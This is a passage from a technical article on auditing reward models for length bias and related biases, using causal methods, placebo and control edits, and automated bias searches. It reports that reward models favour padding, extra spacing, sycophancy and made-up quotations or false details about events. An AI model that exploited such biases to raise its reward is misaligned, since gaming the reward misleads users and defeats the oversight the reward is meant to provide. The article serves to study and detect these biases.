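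This experiment measures the harm from missing combinations more than from a hidden confounder, because the models had access to the rater's objective. Real datasets seldom record that objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge this and suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring their objectives from other information about them.

Preference data also differ from the vaccine studies in that each rater sees both responses. In a vaccine study, selection can make an injection of water appear to save lives. In preference data, if the responses depend on the rater only through the prompt, sorting raters by prompt just changes whose tastes count for which prompts. It cannot create a preference for longer responses that no rater has, so confounding by rater is at best a partial explanation of length bias.

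### Features that go together

Research on reward models often uses "confounding" in a different sense, to mean a correlation among features of the text that does not involve the rater. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), for example, attributes length bias to the confounding effect of certain features, which it tries to separate inside the reward model.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study the two problems separately, with one experiment on correlated features alone. They took responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for truthfulness (z₁) and instruction-following (z₂), and generated labels from the formula r = ¼z₁ + ¾z₂. Because the labels came from a formula rather than from people, raters could not confound the results. They then trained reward models on sets of 15,000 comparisons in which the differences in z₁ and z₂ between the paired responses had a correlation of 0,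 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar test pairs fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. On pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, the two accuracies were 67.8 and 59.7 per cent.

A pair reveals the relative weight of two features only if the features favour different responses. If the feature differences are normally distributed, the share of such pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is now the correlation between the features. The share is 50 per cent at a correlation of 0, about 30 per cent at 0.6 and 14 per cent at 0.9. More data would help here, because informative pairs still occur even when they are rare.

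Whether correlated features count as confounders depends on the choice of treatment. If the treatment is the whole text, length and quality are both parts of it, and neither confounds the other. If the treatment is length alone, quality is a confounder because it is correlated with length and also affects the label.

If the treatment is the choice of language model, length can also be a mediator, a variable through which the treatment has its effect. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) treats length this way in an automatic benchmark, where a language model compares a tested model's responses with a baseline's. The paper fits a logistic regression with terms for the tested model, the output length and the instruction, then predicts how often the tested model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

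*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise represents length, bullet points and confident tone as a "spurious mediator" between the response and its reward. It proposes an instrumental variable to remove confounding by these same features. But such an instrument would have to change the quality of responses without changing anything else that raters notice. Randomly assigning some prompts to a stronger language model would not work, because its responses would probably differ in length and tone as well.

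Correlations alone cannot show which of these diagrams is right. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that reversing the arrow between a confounder and the treatment turns the confounder into a mediator without changing the correlations or the appropriate statistical test. Sodium intake could play either role in a study of energy intake and blood pressure. A regression of labels on length and quality would therefore give the same coefficient for length in either case, and only the interpretation would differ.

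### An illustration with three cases

An invented example can show what a control outcome adds to a placebo edit. Let q be the difference in quality between two responses and l the difference in length, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5. If q and l are jointly normal, the better response is the shorter one in a third of pairs. The reward model may have only an imperfect internal estimate of quality, s = q + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. For simplicity, raters report how strongly they prefer one response, and the reward is the best linear prediction of that report. An answer key gives another measure of quality, w = 0.8q + separate noise. Length has no effect on w once quality is fixed.

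In case A, raters value only q. The best prediction from s and l has the form as + bl, where a and b satisfy

2a + 0.5b = 1

0.5a + b = 0.5

The solution is 0.43s + 0.29l. Length gets a positive weight even though raters don't care about it, because s is noisy and length provides a second clue about quality. Regressing w on s and l gives 0.34s + 0.23l. The coefficient on length in this second regression should have been zero, so the control correctly fails.

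Psychologists know this problem well. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that when a regression adjusts for an imperfect measure of a variable, it can find a false effect of something correlated with that variable. These false positives were most common, in some cases approaching 100 per cent, when samples were large and the measures moderately reliable. Large preference datasets could easily meet both conditions. In case A, collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.29 more precise.

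In case B, raters value q + 0.3l and the model has an exact measure of q. The learned reward is q + 0.30l, which correctly reflects the raters' real preference for length. Regressing w on q and l gives length a coefficient of zero, so the control passes.

Case C combines the two. Raters value q + 0.3l, but the model has only s. Length gets a weight of 0.59, and the control again shows 0.23. Since w changes by 0.8 for each unit of quality, the bias on the scale of the ratings is 0.23/0.8, or 0.29. Subtracting this from 0.59 leaves 0.30, the raters' actual preference for length. The calculation works only if the auditor knows how much w changes with quality.

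| Case | What raters value | Model's measure of quality | Weight of length in the reward | Coefficient of length in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | q | s | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| B | q + 0.3l | q | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | q + 0.3l | s | 0.59 | 0.23 |

A padding edit that adds one unit of length without changing the estimate of quality raises the score in all three cases, by 0.29, 0.30 and 0.59. These increases show that the score depends on length, but the test hardly distinguishes case A, where the dependence is an error of inference, from case B, where it reflects what raters want.

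An answer key is a poor control outcome for a padding edit, because padding never changes whether a response matches the key. The regression instead uses responses whose length varies naturally along with their quality. It adjusts for quality with the same imperfect estimate that the reward model uses, and that estimate is the source of bias in both analyses.

In practice, s is hidden inside a neural network. An auditor with access to the network could leave it unchanged, train a second final layer to predict whether an answer matches the answer key, and check whether padding raises the prediction. In cases A and C, the prediction would rise by 0.23. The control would still miss any part of quality that the key does not measure. For example, long answers might be clearer but no more correct, and the model might measure correctness well but clarity badly. The control would then pass even though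 the reward was biased.

### What the auditor can change, and what somebody has to decide

One could object that audits of reward models don't need negative controls because the auditor writes the texts. On this view, the difference between the scores with and without padding is the causal effect of that edit, and nothing can confound it.

This is correct about the audit, but the confounding is in the training data. The remedy depends on how the model came to reward length, which an edit cannot reveal. In case A, the developer could look for a network that estimates quality better, or collect more pairs in which the shorter response is the better one. Neither would remove the preference for length in case B, because it is in the labels. The developer would have to instruct raters differently or overrule them. The reply also holds only if an edit changes nothing except what the auditor meant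 to change, which is hard to achieve with text.

If raters really like length, a reward model that favors it is arguably not biased. In the terms of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, length then has a causal effect on the label, and the model represents raters' preferences correctly. Developers may still not want that effect, for example because raters take length as a sign of effort and don't check the content. "Bias" can therefore mean a departure from what raters value or from what the developer intends. Case B passes an outcome control like the one in the illustration, which tests for the first kind of departure, but fails a placebo edit, which tests for the second.

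A more technical difficulty is that a response's text determines its length, so two responses with identical words can't differ in length. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, discuss a similar problem in estimating whether polite emails get faster replies than rude ones. Writers may be polite about some topics and rude about others, so a researcher would like to compare emails with the same content. But adjusting for the entire text leaves no polite and rude emails to compare, because the text also determines whether an email is polite, and the probability of politeness given the text is therefore always 0 or 1.

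Gui and Veitch divide the text into a part that depends only on the attribute, a part that depends only on other things, and a part that depends on both. If the attribute is length, the three parts might be filler, the topic, and caveats that appear only when the topic calls for them and there is room. They aim to estimate the effect of changing the attribute while the other two parts stay fixed. For length, this would include the effect of filler but not of the caveats.

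To estimate this effect, they train a language model to predict the outcome twice for each text, once as if the attribute were present and once as if it were absent. They then adjust for these two predictions instead of the full text. The predictions should retain the information that matters for the outcome and leave out wording that only reveals whether the attribute is present. In their tests, this greatly reduced bias and gave more reliable confidence intervals than using the predictions directly.

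The method requires that readers perceive the attribute as the writer intended, which is easy to satisfy for length. It also requires that texts with the same remaining content sometimes have the attribute and sometimes lack it, which is harder to satisfy for length. If the only way to lengthen a good answer about sleep is to say more about sleep, long and short answers never have the same content, and we can't use the data to estimate the effect of length separately from the effect of content.

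Even a perfect separation would not settle whether length should count. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this question in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a study of 42 prediction tasks, from upvotes for short stories to the acceptance of academic papers. They argue that no statistic computed from the texts, a feature and the labels can establish that the feature is spurious. Even a complete causal diagram would only show the paths by which the feature predicts the label. Calling one of those paths illegitimate requires an argument about what the labels are supposed to measure.

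One test works like a negative control. It applies a criterion that supposedly measures a quality such as pacing to copies of the texts with the words shuffled. Shuffling destroys argument and pacing but preserves length, vocabulary and punctuation. If the criterion still separates successful texts from unsuccessful ones, it must depend on something other than the quality it is named after.

Spangher and colleagues checked this test by adding a footnote mark to the end of 55 per cent of popular jokes and 15 per cent of unpopular ones. They wrote a criterion that detected the mark but described it as "typographic closure after the punchline". The criterion scored 0.70 on the ordinary jokes and 0.51 on the shuffled ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The test missed the artefact because shuffling had moved the mark away from the end, where the criterion checked for it. Comparing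 jokes that all had the mark, or all lacked it, exposed the problem because the criterion's score dropped to 0.50.

Shuffling cannot test for the effect of length, because a shuffled text has as many words as the original. Spangher and colleagues leave the decision to a language model, use a second model to arbitrate disagreements, and record the evidence so that others can challenge the result. They also warn that controlling for length changes the question. A model fitted within groups of similar length predicts which of two similarly long stories people prefer. Subtracting the part of a score that length predicts also removes some quality, because a longer story may be better.

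Sometimes the user settles the matter by asking for a particular length. If the prompt asks for at most 50 words, padding a 45-word answer to 70 makes it worse, and the no-effect condition fails. Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, deal with such requests by keeping the response fixed and comparing two prompts:

P(x fits y better than x′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x′, y))

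Cai and colleagues train their reward model on the usual comparisons and on comparisons of the same response under two prompts, the original and a version that adds a length requirement. A response that breaks the requirement should score lower under the second prompt. Both scores are for the same response, so a constant bonus for length cancels out. This comparison would be meaningless for an ordinary reward model, whose scores for different prompts have no common zero. Cai and colleagues report less length bias and better compliance with length instructions.

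### Correcting the estimate

Epidemiologists increasingly want to use negative controls to remove bias as well as detect it. The correction from 0.59 to 0.30 in case C is an example, and it requires knowing how strongly the check responds to quality. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018), in *A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects*, prove that without such knowledge, the data cannot determine even the sign of the treatment's effect in a simple linear model with a treatment, an outcome, one control outcome and one hidden confounder. If the researcher knows the ratio of the confounder's effect on the outcome to its effect on the control, Rohde and Hazlett's subtraction gives the treatment's effect, with this ratio as the multiplier m.

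In case C the ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Assuming a wrong value can greatly distort the corrected length effect. An auditor who assumed that the check changed by 0.5 for each unit of quality would get a corrected effect of 0.13, while one who assumed 1 would get 0.36. One who assumed 0.39 would get an effect of zero and conclude that the raters had no taste for length.

Control-outcome calibration, which Tchetgen Tchetgen proposed in 2013, does not need the ratio because it uses the outcome itself as a stand-in for the confounder. Bots and colleagues describe it as a search in which the researcher guesses the size of the treatment's effect, subtracts that effect from the outcome, and regresses the control outcome on the adjusted outcome and the treatment. The guess is right when the treatment no longer predicts the control outcome in that regression. In case C, subtracting 0.3l from the ratings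 leaves exactly q, and length does not help predict w once q is known. The search therefore ends at 0.30, and the researcher does not need to know the 0.8.

This method assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone and that the adjusted outcome captures whatever links the treatment to the control. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that random error in the outcome is enough to bias the result, although it would not bias an ordinary linear regression. If the ratings in case C contained noise with a variance of 1, the search would end at −0.37, making a real preference for length look like a dislike. With the average of ten independent ratings, it would end at 0.23.

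Preference labels are even less suitable than noisy ratings, because each is a single choice between two responses, often by one person. The constant-effect assumption is unnecessary when treatment and outcome are both binary, but the potential label would still have to account for the whole connection between length and the check, and one choice gives very little information about quality. *Kernel Single Proxy Control for Deterministic Confounding* (2023) extends single-control correction to continuous treatments, which would include length, but notes that single-control methods restrict the form of the confounding more than two-control methods do.

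The alternative is to estimate the ratio with a second proxy, another variable associated with the hidden confounder. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) explains that recovering the full relationship between a hidden variable and its proxies takes at least three independent proxies, but two can be enough to identify the causal effect. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen use a negative control exposure and a negative control outcome. Once the treatment is fixed, any association between the negative control exposure and either outcome must come from the confounder, so the two associations give the ratio.

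In case C, the model's estimate s can serve as the control exposure. At a given length, its coefficient is 0.43 for the ratings and 0.34 for the check. The correction is then

0.59 − (0.43/0.34) × 0.23 ≈ 0.30

This recovers the right answer without outside knowledge, but only because the errors in s and w are independent. Suppose a confident tone inflates both the model's estimate of quality and the check. If the check contains 0.4 times the model's error, the same formula gives 0.50. If it contains 0.8 times the error, the check is a noisy copy of s, so the control gives zero and the estimate stays at 0.59. An auditor might be falsely reassured by the passed test and the unchanged estimate.

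This is a serious obstacle for text. In *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024) wanted to compare two kinds of drugs for stroke patients when the records did not show who had an irregular heartbeat. They had language models infer this condition from clinical notes and used the inferences as the two proxies. They prove that two inferences from the same note violate the independence requirement, because the note's wording influences both, even among patients with the same condition. Their method therefore needs two notes that are independent given the condition and the recorded patient data. They suggest using, for example, a nursing note and a report on a heart scan, which probably have different authors.

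The notes must also date from before the treatment, because the drug or its outcome could influence what later notes contain. In theory one language model can read both notes, but in experiments based on real clinical notes, Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith found that they needed two different models. They also measure the association between the two proxies and stop the analysis if it suggests a violated assumption. The estimates had little bias when the proxies passed this check, but were often wrong when they failed.

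The quality of a response seems unlikely to meet these conditions. Two language models that grade the same response both depend on its wording, and usually no second document records its quality. The grades also come after the treatment, which is the response itself. An answer key or a program that runs submitted code is more promising because its errors are less likely to depend on tone. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) extends proxy methods to more than three imperfect AI measurements of a hidden category. More measurements may improve precision, but they won't remove an error that all the models make about the same passage.

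Two-proxy correction looks better suited to confounding by rater. A rater's medical expertise exists before the comparison and may show in their other writing. Two of the rater's messages from unrelated conversations could supply the proxies, much as Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith suggest using separate social media posts by one person. The developer would need permission to use the messages, and the two would have to be independent given the rater's expertise. They might not be if both reflected the rater's interest in the same disease.

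Auditors cannot check such assumptions against the data. In simulations by Penning de Vries and Groenwold, violating them sometimes left the two-proxy estimate much further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate. Their paper also cites a study by Vlassis and colleagues in which the uncorrected estimate was consistently better. An auditor who knows only that the check's response to quality in case C is between 0.5 and 1 would do better to report a length effect between 0.13 and 0.36 than to pick a single corrected value.

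## Experiments that change one feature of a response

An auditor who writes the responses needs fewer of these assumptions than one who relies on recorded labels. In the basic experiment, the auditor edits one feature of a response and compares the scores of the original and edited versions for the same prompt. The edit must leave the other features unchanged, which is difficult to achieve.

### Rewriting a response twice

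In *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use the language model GPT-4o to edit the responses, then correct for the side effects of its edits. They tell GPT-4o to change only an answer's length, but it changes other features too. When it shortened film reviews, it also removed stray HTML tags, and its versions of casual forum posts are tidier and slightly more formal than the originals. A reward model may score tidy text higher, so comparing an original with its rewrite mixes the effect of length with the effect of tidying.

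Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the response a second time, back to the original length category, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Both then have GPT-4o's style. For a short response y to prompt x, the procedure is:

1. Ask for a longer version of y, called y₁.
2. Ask for a shorter version of y₁, called y₂.
3. Calculate r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

For a long response, GPT-4o shortens the text and then lengthens the shortened version. The estimate for that response is the lengthened version's score minus the shortened version's. The average of these estimates over all responses is the estimated effect of length.

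One short answer in their data lists the advantages of solid-state drives. ArmoRM, a public reward model, gives a score of 0.134 to the original answer, 0.174 to GPT-4o's longer rewrite, and 0.163 to that rewrite after GPT-4o shortened it again. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but 0.010 when the two rewrites are compared. The difference of about 0.03 comes from other changes GPT-4o made.

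Reber and colleagues list the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from the same dataset, four short and four long. The table gives the averages.

| Original answer | Score of original | After first rewrite | After second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.109 | 0.138 (longer) | 0.134 (short again) |
| Long | 0.123 | 0.114 (shorter) | 0.114 (long again) |

The average effect of length in these eight answers is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. Eight answers are too few to measure ArmoRM's length bias, but they show that the correction can change the estimate a lot.

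The method contains a placebo test. The original and the second rewrite have roughly the same length, so a difference between their scores must come from the rewriting. For the short answers, this difference is 0.025. Subtracting it from the single-rewrite estimate of 0.029 leaves 0.004, which is the double-rewrite estimate for these answers. RATE is therefore a case of Rohde and Hazlett's correction with a multiplier of 1. Reber and colleagues credit Nikolaos Ignatiadis with suggesting the second rewrite as a way to check whether the first rewrites were perfect.

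Two assumptions justify the multiplier of 1. The first is that the score is a sum of two parts:

r = g(length, topic) + h(style)

"Topic" stands for everything rewriting leaves unchanged, and "style" for everything it may change by accident. The second assumption is that the style of a rewrite comes from the same distribution whether GPT-4o lengthens or shortens the response. The style terms then cancel on average, leaving g(long, topic) − g(short, topic). Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the estimate is unbiased and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

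The second assumption is doubtful for length. GPT-4o's longer answer about solid-state drives explains points that the original only listed. If lengthening adds explanations and shortening removes them, the difference in reward between the two rewrites includes the value of the explanations. RATE can remove the effect of general polish, but it cannot separate length from the content of the extra words, so a positive estimate does not prove length bias.

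Even so, the correction makes a clear difference to the results. In one test, Reber and colleagues treated a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model. They expected length to have almost no effect on its scores, because a long film review is no more positive than a short one. They then selected about 9,000 reviews so that positive reviews were increasingly likely to be long. The naive estimate, the average score of long reviews minus that of short ones, rose with this correlation, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. If 70 per cent of positive reviews and 30 per cent of negative ones are long, the naive estimate will be 40 per cent of the gap in average score between positive and negative reviews, even if length has no effect.

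For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a real reward model, the naive estimate of length bias was also larger than the RATE estimate. Reber and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations overstated this model's length bias because longer responses in the test data also differed in other ways. Some of the published evidence for length bias may have the same flaw.

### Exaggerated features and human judgement

A difference in score shows that a reward model responds to a feature, but not whether it should. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had people judge the same pairs of responses as the models. They used the double-rewrite method to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They used 100 questions per feature and collected three human judgements per pair. They tested four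 reward models trained on the Skywork collection of preference data, and three language models instructed to choose between responses.

The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model preferred the exaggerated version. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the model's choice differed from the majority choice of the raters.

The reward models scored the exaggerated version higher in over 60 per cent of cases, with rates of 60.1 per cent for verbose responses and 89.5 per cent for structured ones. Overall, they ranked 39.4 per cent of pairs differently from the majority of raters. For jargon and vagueness, they did so on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

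Raters preferred the structured versions about as often as the reward models did, and miscalibration was lowest for this feature, at 12.6 per cent. Without the human judgements, the preference for structure would have looked like the worst bias of the five. For sycophancy, reward models and raters chose the sycophantic version at similar rates but disagreed on 40.6 per cent of the pairs, which a comparison of the overall rates alone would have missed.

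Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the amount of each feature correlated with people's choices and with those of a strong reward model. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model, so raters on the whole slightly disliked the features while the model favoured them. The averages combine very different features, such as lists, which can make an answer clearer, and vagueness, which rarely improves one.

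The result for length is weaker than the others. With 100 pairs, one model's skew rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so 60.1 per cent is only about two standard errors above an even split. The longer versions also added information, which some readers would reasonably prefer. In the paper's example, a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise becomes a longer sentence that also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol.

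A skew rate can also make a small bias look large, because it measures how often the model prefers a feature, not by how much. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the five features in a sample of 2,500 training comparisons. When only one response had jargon, raters chose that response 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would add ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18, to the score of any response with jargon. Among pairs that were otherwise equal, it would prefer the response with jargon 100 per cent of the time, although it would give only a 54.4 per cent probability that raters would choose that response. An audit should therefore also report the average difference in score.

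Developers can also use such pairs for training. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, train a reward model on pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated version was the rejected response, average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, although miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy.

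### Long and short solutions to the same problem

There is less dispute about the quality of answers in school mathematics. Fein and colleagues had a small language model attempt each of a set of problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, 100 times. For each problem, they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, with average lengths of 171 and 184 words. The same language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. Five reward models chose between the correct and incorrect solutions, once with the concise version of the correct one and once with the verbose version. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

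| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, an older model, could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. When the correct solution was much longer, it chose that solution 84 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only this figure could mistake it for skill at mathematics. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had trained them on data selected to discourage a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

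These figures probably understate how much length affects the scores, because the test detects a change in score only if it reverses a choice. A reward model could take 0.5 off the score of every verbose solution and still rank nearly all of them above the incorrect solutions, if the incorrect ones scored much lower.

The experiment also lacks a verbose incorrect solution. Including one would show whether DeBERTa was responding to length alone, which seems likely, or whether fuller working made correctness easier to recognise. A fairly weak language model wrote the verbose versions, so the newer models may have been correctly penalising mistakes it introduced.

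Fein and colleagues provide some evidence against that explanation. They averaged each reward model's internal activations over verbose solutions and over concise ones, took the difference between the averages as a "length direction", and removed it from the activations. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. Scattered mistakes in the verbose solutions would be unlikely to lie along one direction. However, the direction would capture anything the verbose solutions had in common, such as restating the question, so it may not represent length alone.

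The same study includes an edit that should raise the score: adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a wrong answer, which makes it less misleading. On multiple-choice versions of the mathematics problems, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer to the direct one in only 0.7 per cent of cases. Hedging a correct answer also made the reward models less likely to choose it over a direct wrong one. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models and four datasets. This result is easier to interpret than the one for length, because few people would argue that a confident wrong answer is better than a hesitant right one.

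### Searching for biases that nobody suspected

All these experiments start with a feature that somebody already suspects. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead use a language model to suggest features. This model reads several responses to a prompt with their scores, and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. A second language model rewrites a response twice, once with the feature and once without it. The feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the version with the feature less than half the time. The search keeps the most promising features, generates variations of them, and repeats the process.

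Wang and colleagues applied the method to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (the Skywork-Llama-8B of the mathematics experiment) with prompts on 20 topics. They checked the surviving features on new prompts, using rewriters from three companies and a correction for the number of features tested, which left 17 candidates. Ten of these were significant for both the reward model and the judge on a final set of prompts that the search had not used.

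The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words. The search found it by accident after a typing error appeared in one of the sampled responses.

| Feature proposed | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

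These figures are from prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on politics. The preference appeared on most conversational topics, but not all. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.41 corresponds to a predicted preference of 60 per cent. Extra spaces are also a better placebo edit than padding, because they add no content and barely lengthen the reading time, so there is no obvious reason for them to raise the score.

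A more worrying discovery from the search was that the reward model favoured made-up quotations from officials in responses to questions about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature that they had defined themselves, the presence of specific false details about the event. Such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93 per cent. The judge preferred the version with false details in only 15.6 per cent of cases.

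The search can find a bias only if the judge does not share it, because a feature that both the judge and the reward model favour counts as a merit. Shared bias is a real risk, since the three language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as evaluators chose sycophantic responses about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer and may be better in this respect. The rewriters also had instructions to keep each response at about the same length, so the method is poorly suited to finding length bias. As a sensible positive control, Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases to see whether the search would find them.

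A bias may also appear only on certain prompts. The same reward model strongly preferred lists when the user asked for a how-to guide, but not across a broad mixture of prompts. An audit on one set of prompts can therefore miss a bias that is strong on another set.

### Turning comparisons into hypothesis tests

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal test of whether an edit has changed a reward model's behaviour. The test starts with comparisons for which the better response is known. For each comparison, it calculates the model's confidence M, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would choose the better response.

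They then edit the texts, for example by adding emphasis to the prompt or changing the style of the responses, and calculate the new confidence M′. The null hypothesis is that the edit does not systematically change confidence. The alternative is that the edit lowers it.

The test uses the drop in confidence for each comparison, d = M − M′. If the edit makes no difference, each drop is as likely to be positive as negative. The software therefore flips the signs of the drops at random, recalculates the test statistic, and repeats this B times. If c of these random results are at least as large as the real one, then

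p = (c + 1)/(B + 1)

The added 1 keeps the p-value above zero and makes the test slightly conservative. The method does not assume that the drops are normally distributed, which is useful because confidence can only be between 0 and 1.

Zang and colleagues reject a reward model only if the p-value is small and the effect size exceeds a chosen margin. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. Suppose that confidence falls by 0.02 on average over 1,000 comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The p-value is about 0.001, but the effect size is only 0.1, so the model would pass with a margin of 0.2. Without the effect-size condition, a model could fail because of a trivial drop if the sample were very large.

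Effect size is a questionable unit for the margin, however, because it depends on how consistent a drop is as well as how large it is. If the average drop were still 0.02 but the standard deviation were also 0.02, the effect size would be 1 and the model would fail, even though its average drop in confidence was no larger. A margin in units of probability would be easier to interpret.

Zang and colleagues test ten kinds of edit. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40 per cent. They therefore use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures.

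The test could still miss length bias. Confidence depends on the difference between two scores, so if an edit adds the same padding to both responses and the reward model gives each the same bonus, the bonuses cancel out. Padding only the better response would raise confidence, and the test detects only a fall. To detect length bias, an auditor would have to pad only the worse response.

### Whether placebo edits are really inert

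A failed placebo test is convincing only if the edit was harmless. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) provides evidence on this from concept probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property such as sentiment from a language model's internal activations. A reward model also uses a small final layer to compute its score from activations, but its training usually changes the rest of the network too.

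Klein needed edits that would change one property of a text (the nuisance) but not the property the probe was supposed to measure. In product reviews, replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" removes a negation but should leave the sentiment the same. Two language models judged the edits without being told which text was the original. They accepted 93 per cent of edits that changed the gender of the person in a biography, but only 58 per cent of the negation edits. They accepted 41 per cent of the edits to restaurant reviews, although people had written those.

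Two language models reread the accepted negation edits and judged that 12 to 22 per cent still changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or left the text broken. Replacing "not good" with "bad", for example, arguably makes a review more negative. Klein reports only poor to moderate agreement between the two models, so these ratings are uncertain.

As a baseline, Klein also made placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms. The median change in score ranged from 0.01 to 0.06 across the settings, where 1 is the average gap between the two classes that the probe was meant to separate. Negation edits changed scores by 0.07 to 0.09, compared with 0.03 for placebo edits on the same kind of review. Changing any words at all could therefore account for a third or more of the apparent effect of negation.

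These are absolute changes, which cannot cancel out. The average signed change can be much smaller, even near zero, when an edit raises some scores and lowers others. On restaurant reviews, Klein found that edits to the nuisance moved one group of probes by a median of 0.25 in absolute terms but by only 0.07 when increases and decreases could offset each other. For a reward model, the signed average shows whether there is a systematic bias, and the absolute change shows how unpredictable individual responses' scores are.

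The placebo edits in the restaurant reviews were also smaller than the edits they were compared with. A larger edit has more opportunities to change something by accident. This matters even more in tests of length, where swapping in a few synonyms is not a fair baseline for adding 300 words. RATE's second rewrite is a better baseline because it changes about as much text as the first. For padding, the closest equivalent might be to replace 300 words of a response with 300 others that have the same meaning.

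### Why an audit also needs edits that should change the score

Auditors can reduce false alarms by using gentler edits, but then a reward model that hardly distinguishes between responses will pass. The DeBERTa model became such a model after Fein and colleagues removed the length direction from its activations. It then chose the correct solution 45.8 per cent of the time when that solution was concise and 46.6 per cent when it was verbose. The gap had shrunk from 34.2 percentage points to 0.8, the smallest of the five models after the same treatment. The length test alone would therefore rank it best, even though it chose the correct solution no more often than chance.

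Chen and colleagues tested seven language models as judges of scientific claims. These were not trained reward models, but they had a milder form of the same weakness. They kept 94.5 per cent of their verdicts under harmless edits, but changed only 31.9 per cent of the verdicts that should have changed.

These rates imply that a changed verdict is much more informative than an unchanged one. The judges changed their verdict after 5.5 per cent of harmless edits, and were nearly six times as likely to change it when the edit altered the claim. They were only about 1.4 times as likely to keep their verdict after a harmless edit as after one that altered the claim.

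Some edits widened the scope of a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim stronger, for example by changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". The judges detected changes of scope more often, by 12.1 percentage points, and the difference was in the same direction for all seven. A positive control therefore shows sensitivity only to the kind of error it contains. Swapping a correct final answer for a wrong one would not show whether a reward model detects an overstated claim.

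To compare the judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked them for graded scores instead of a yes or no and set the cut-offs themselves. The same procedure would work with a reward model, whose scores are already graded. Suppose that harmless edits change the score by an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that about 90 per cent of the changes are between −0.49 and +0.49. Suppose also that edits that introduce an error lower the score by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model would pass a placebo test based on the average change, but about half of the errors would change the score no more than harmless edits usually do.

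## Comparisons in which neither response should win

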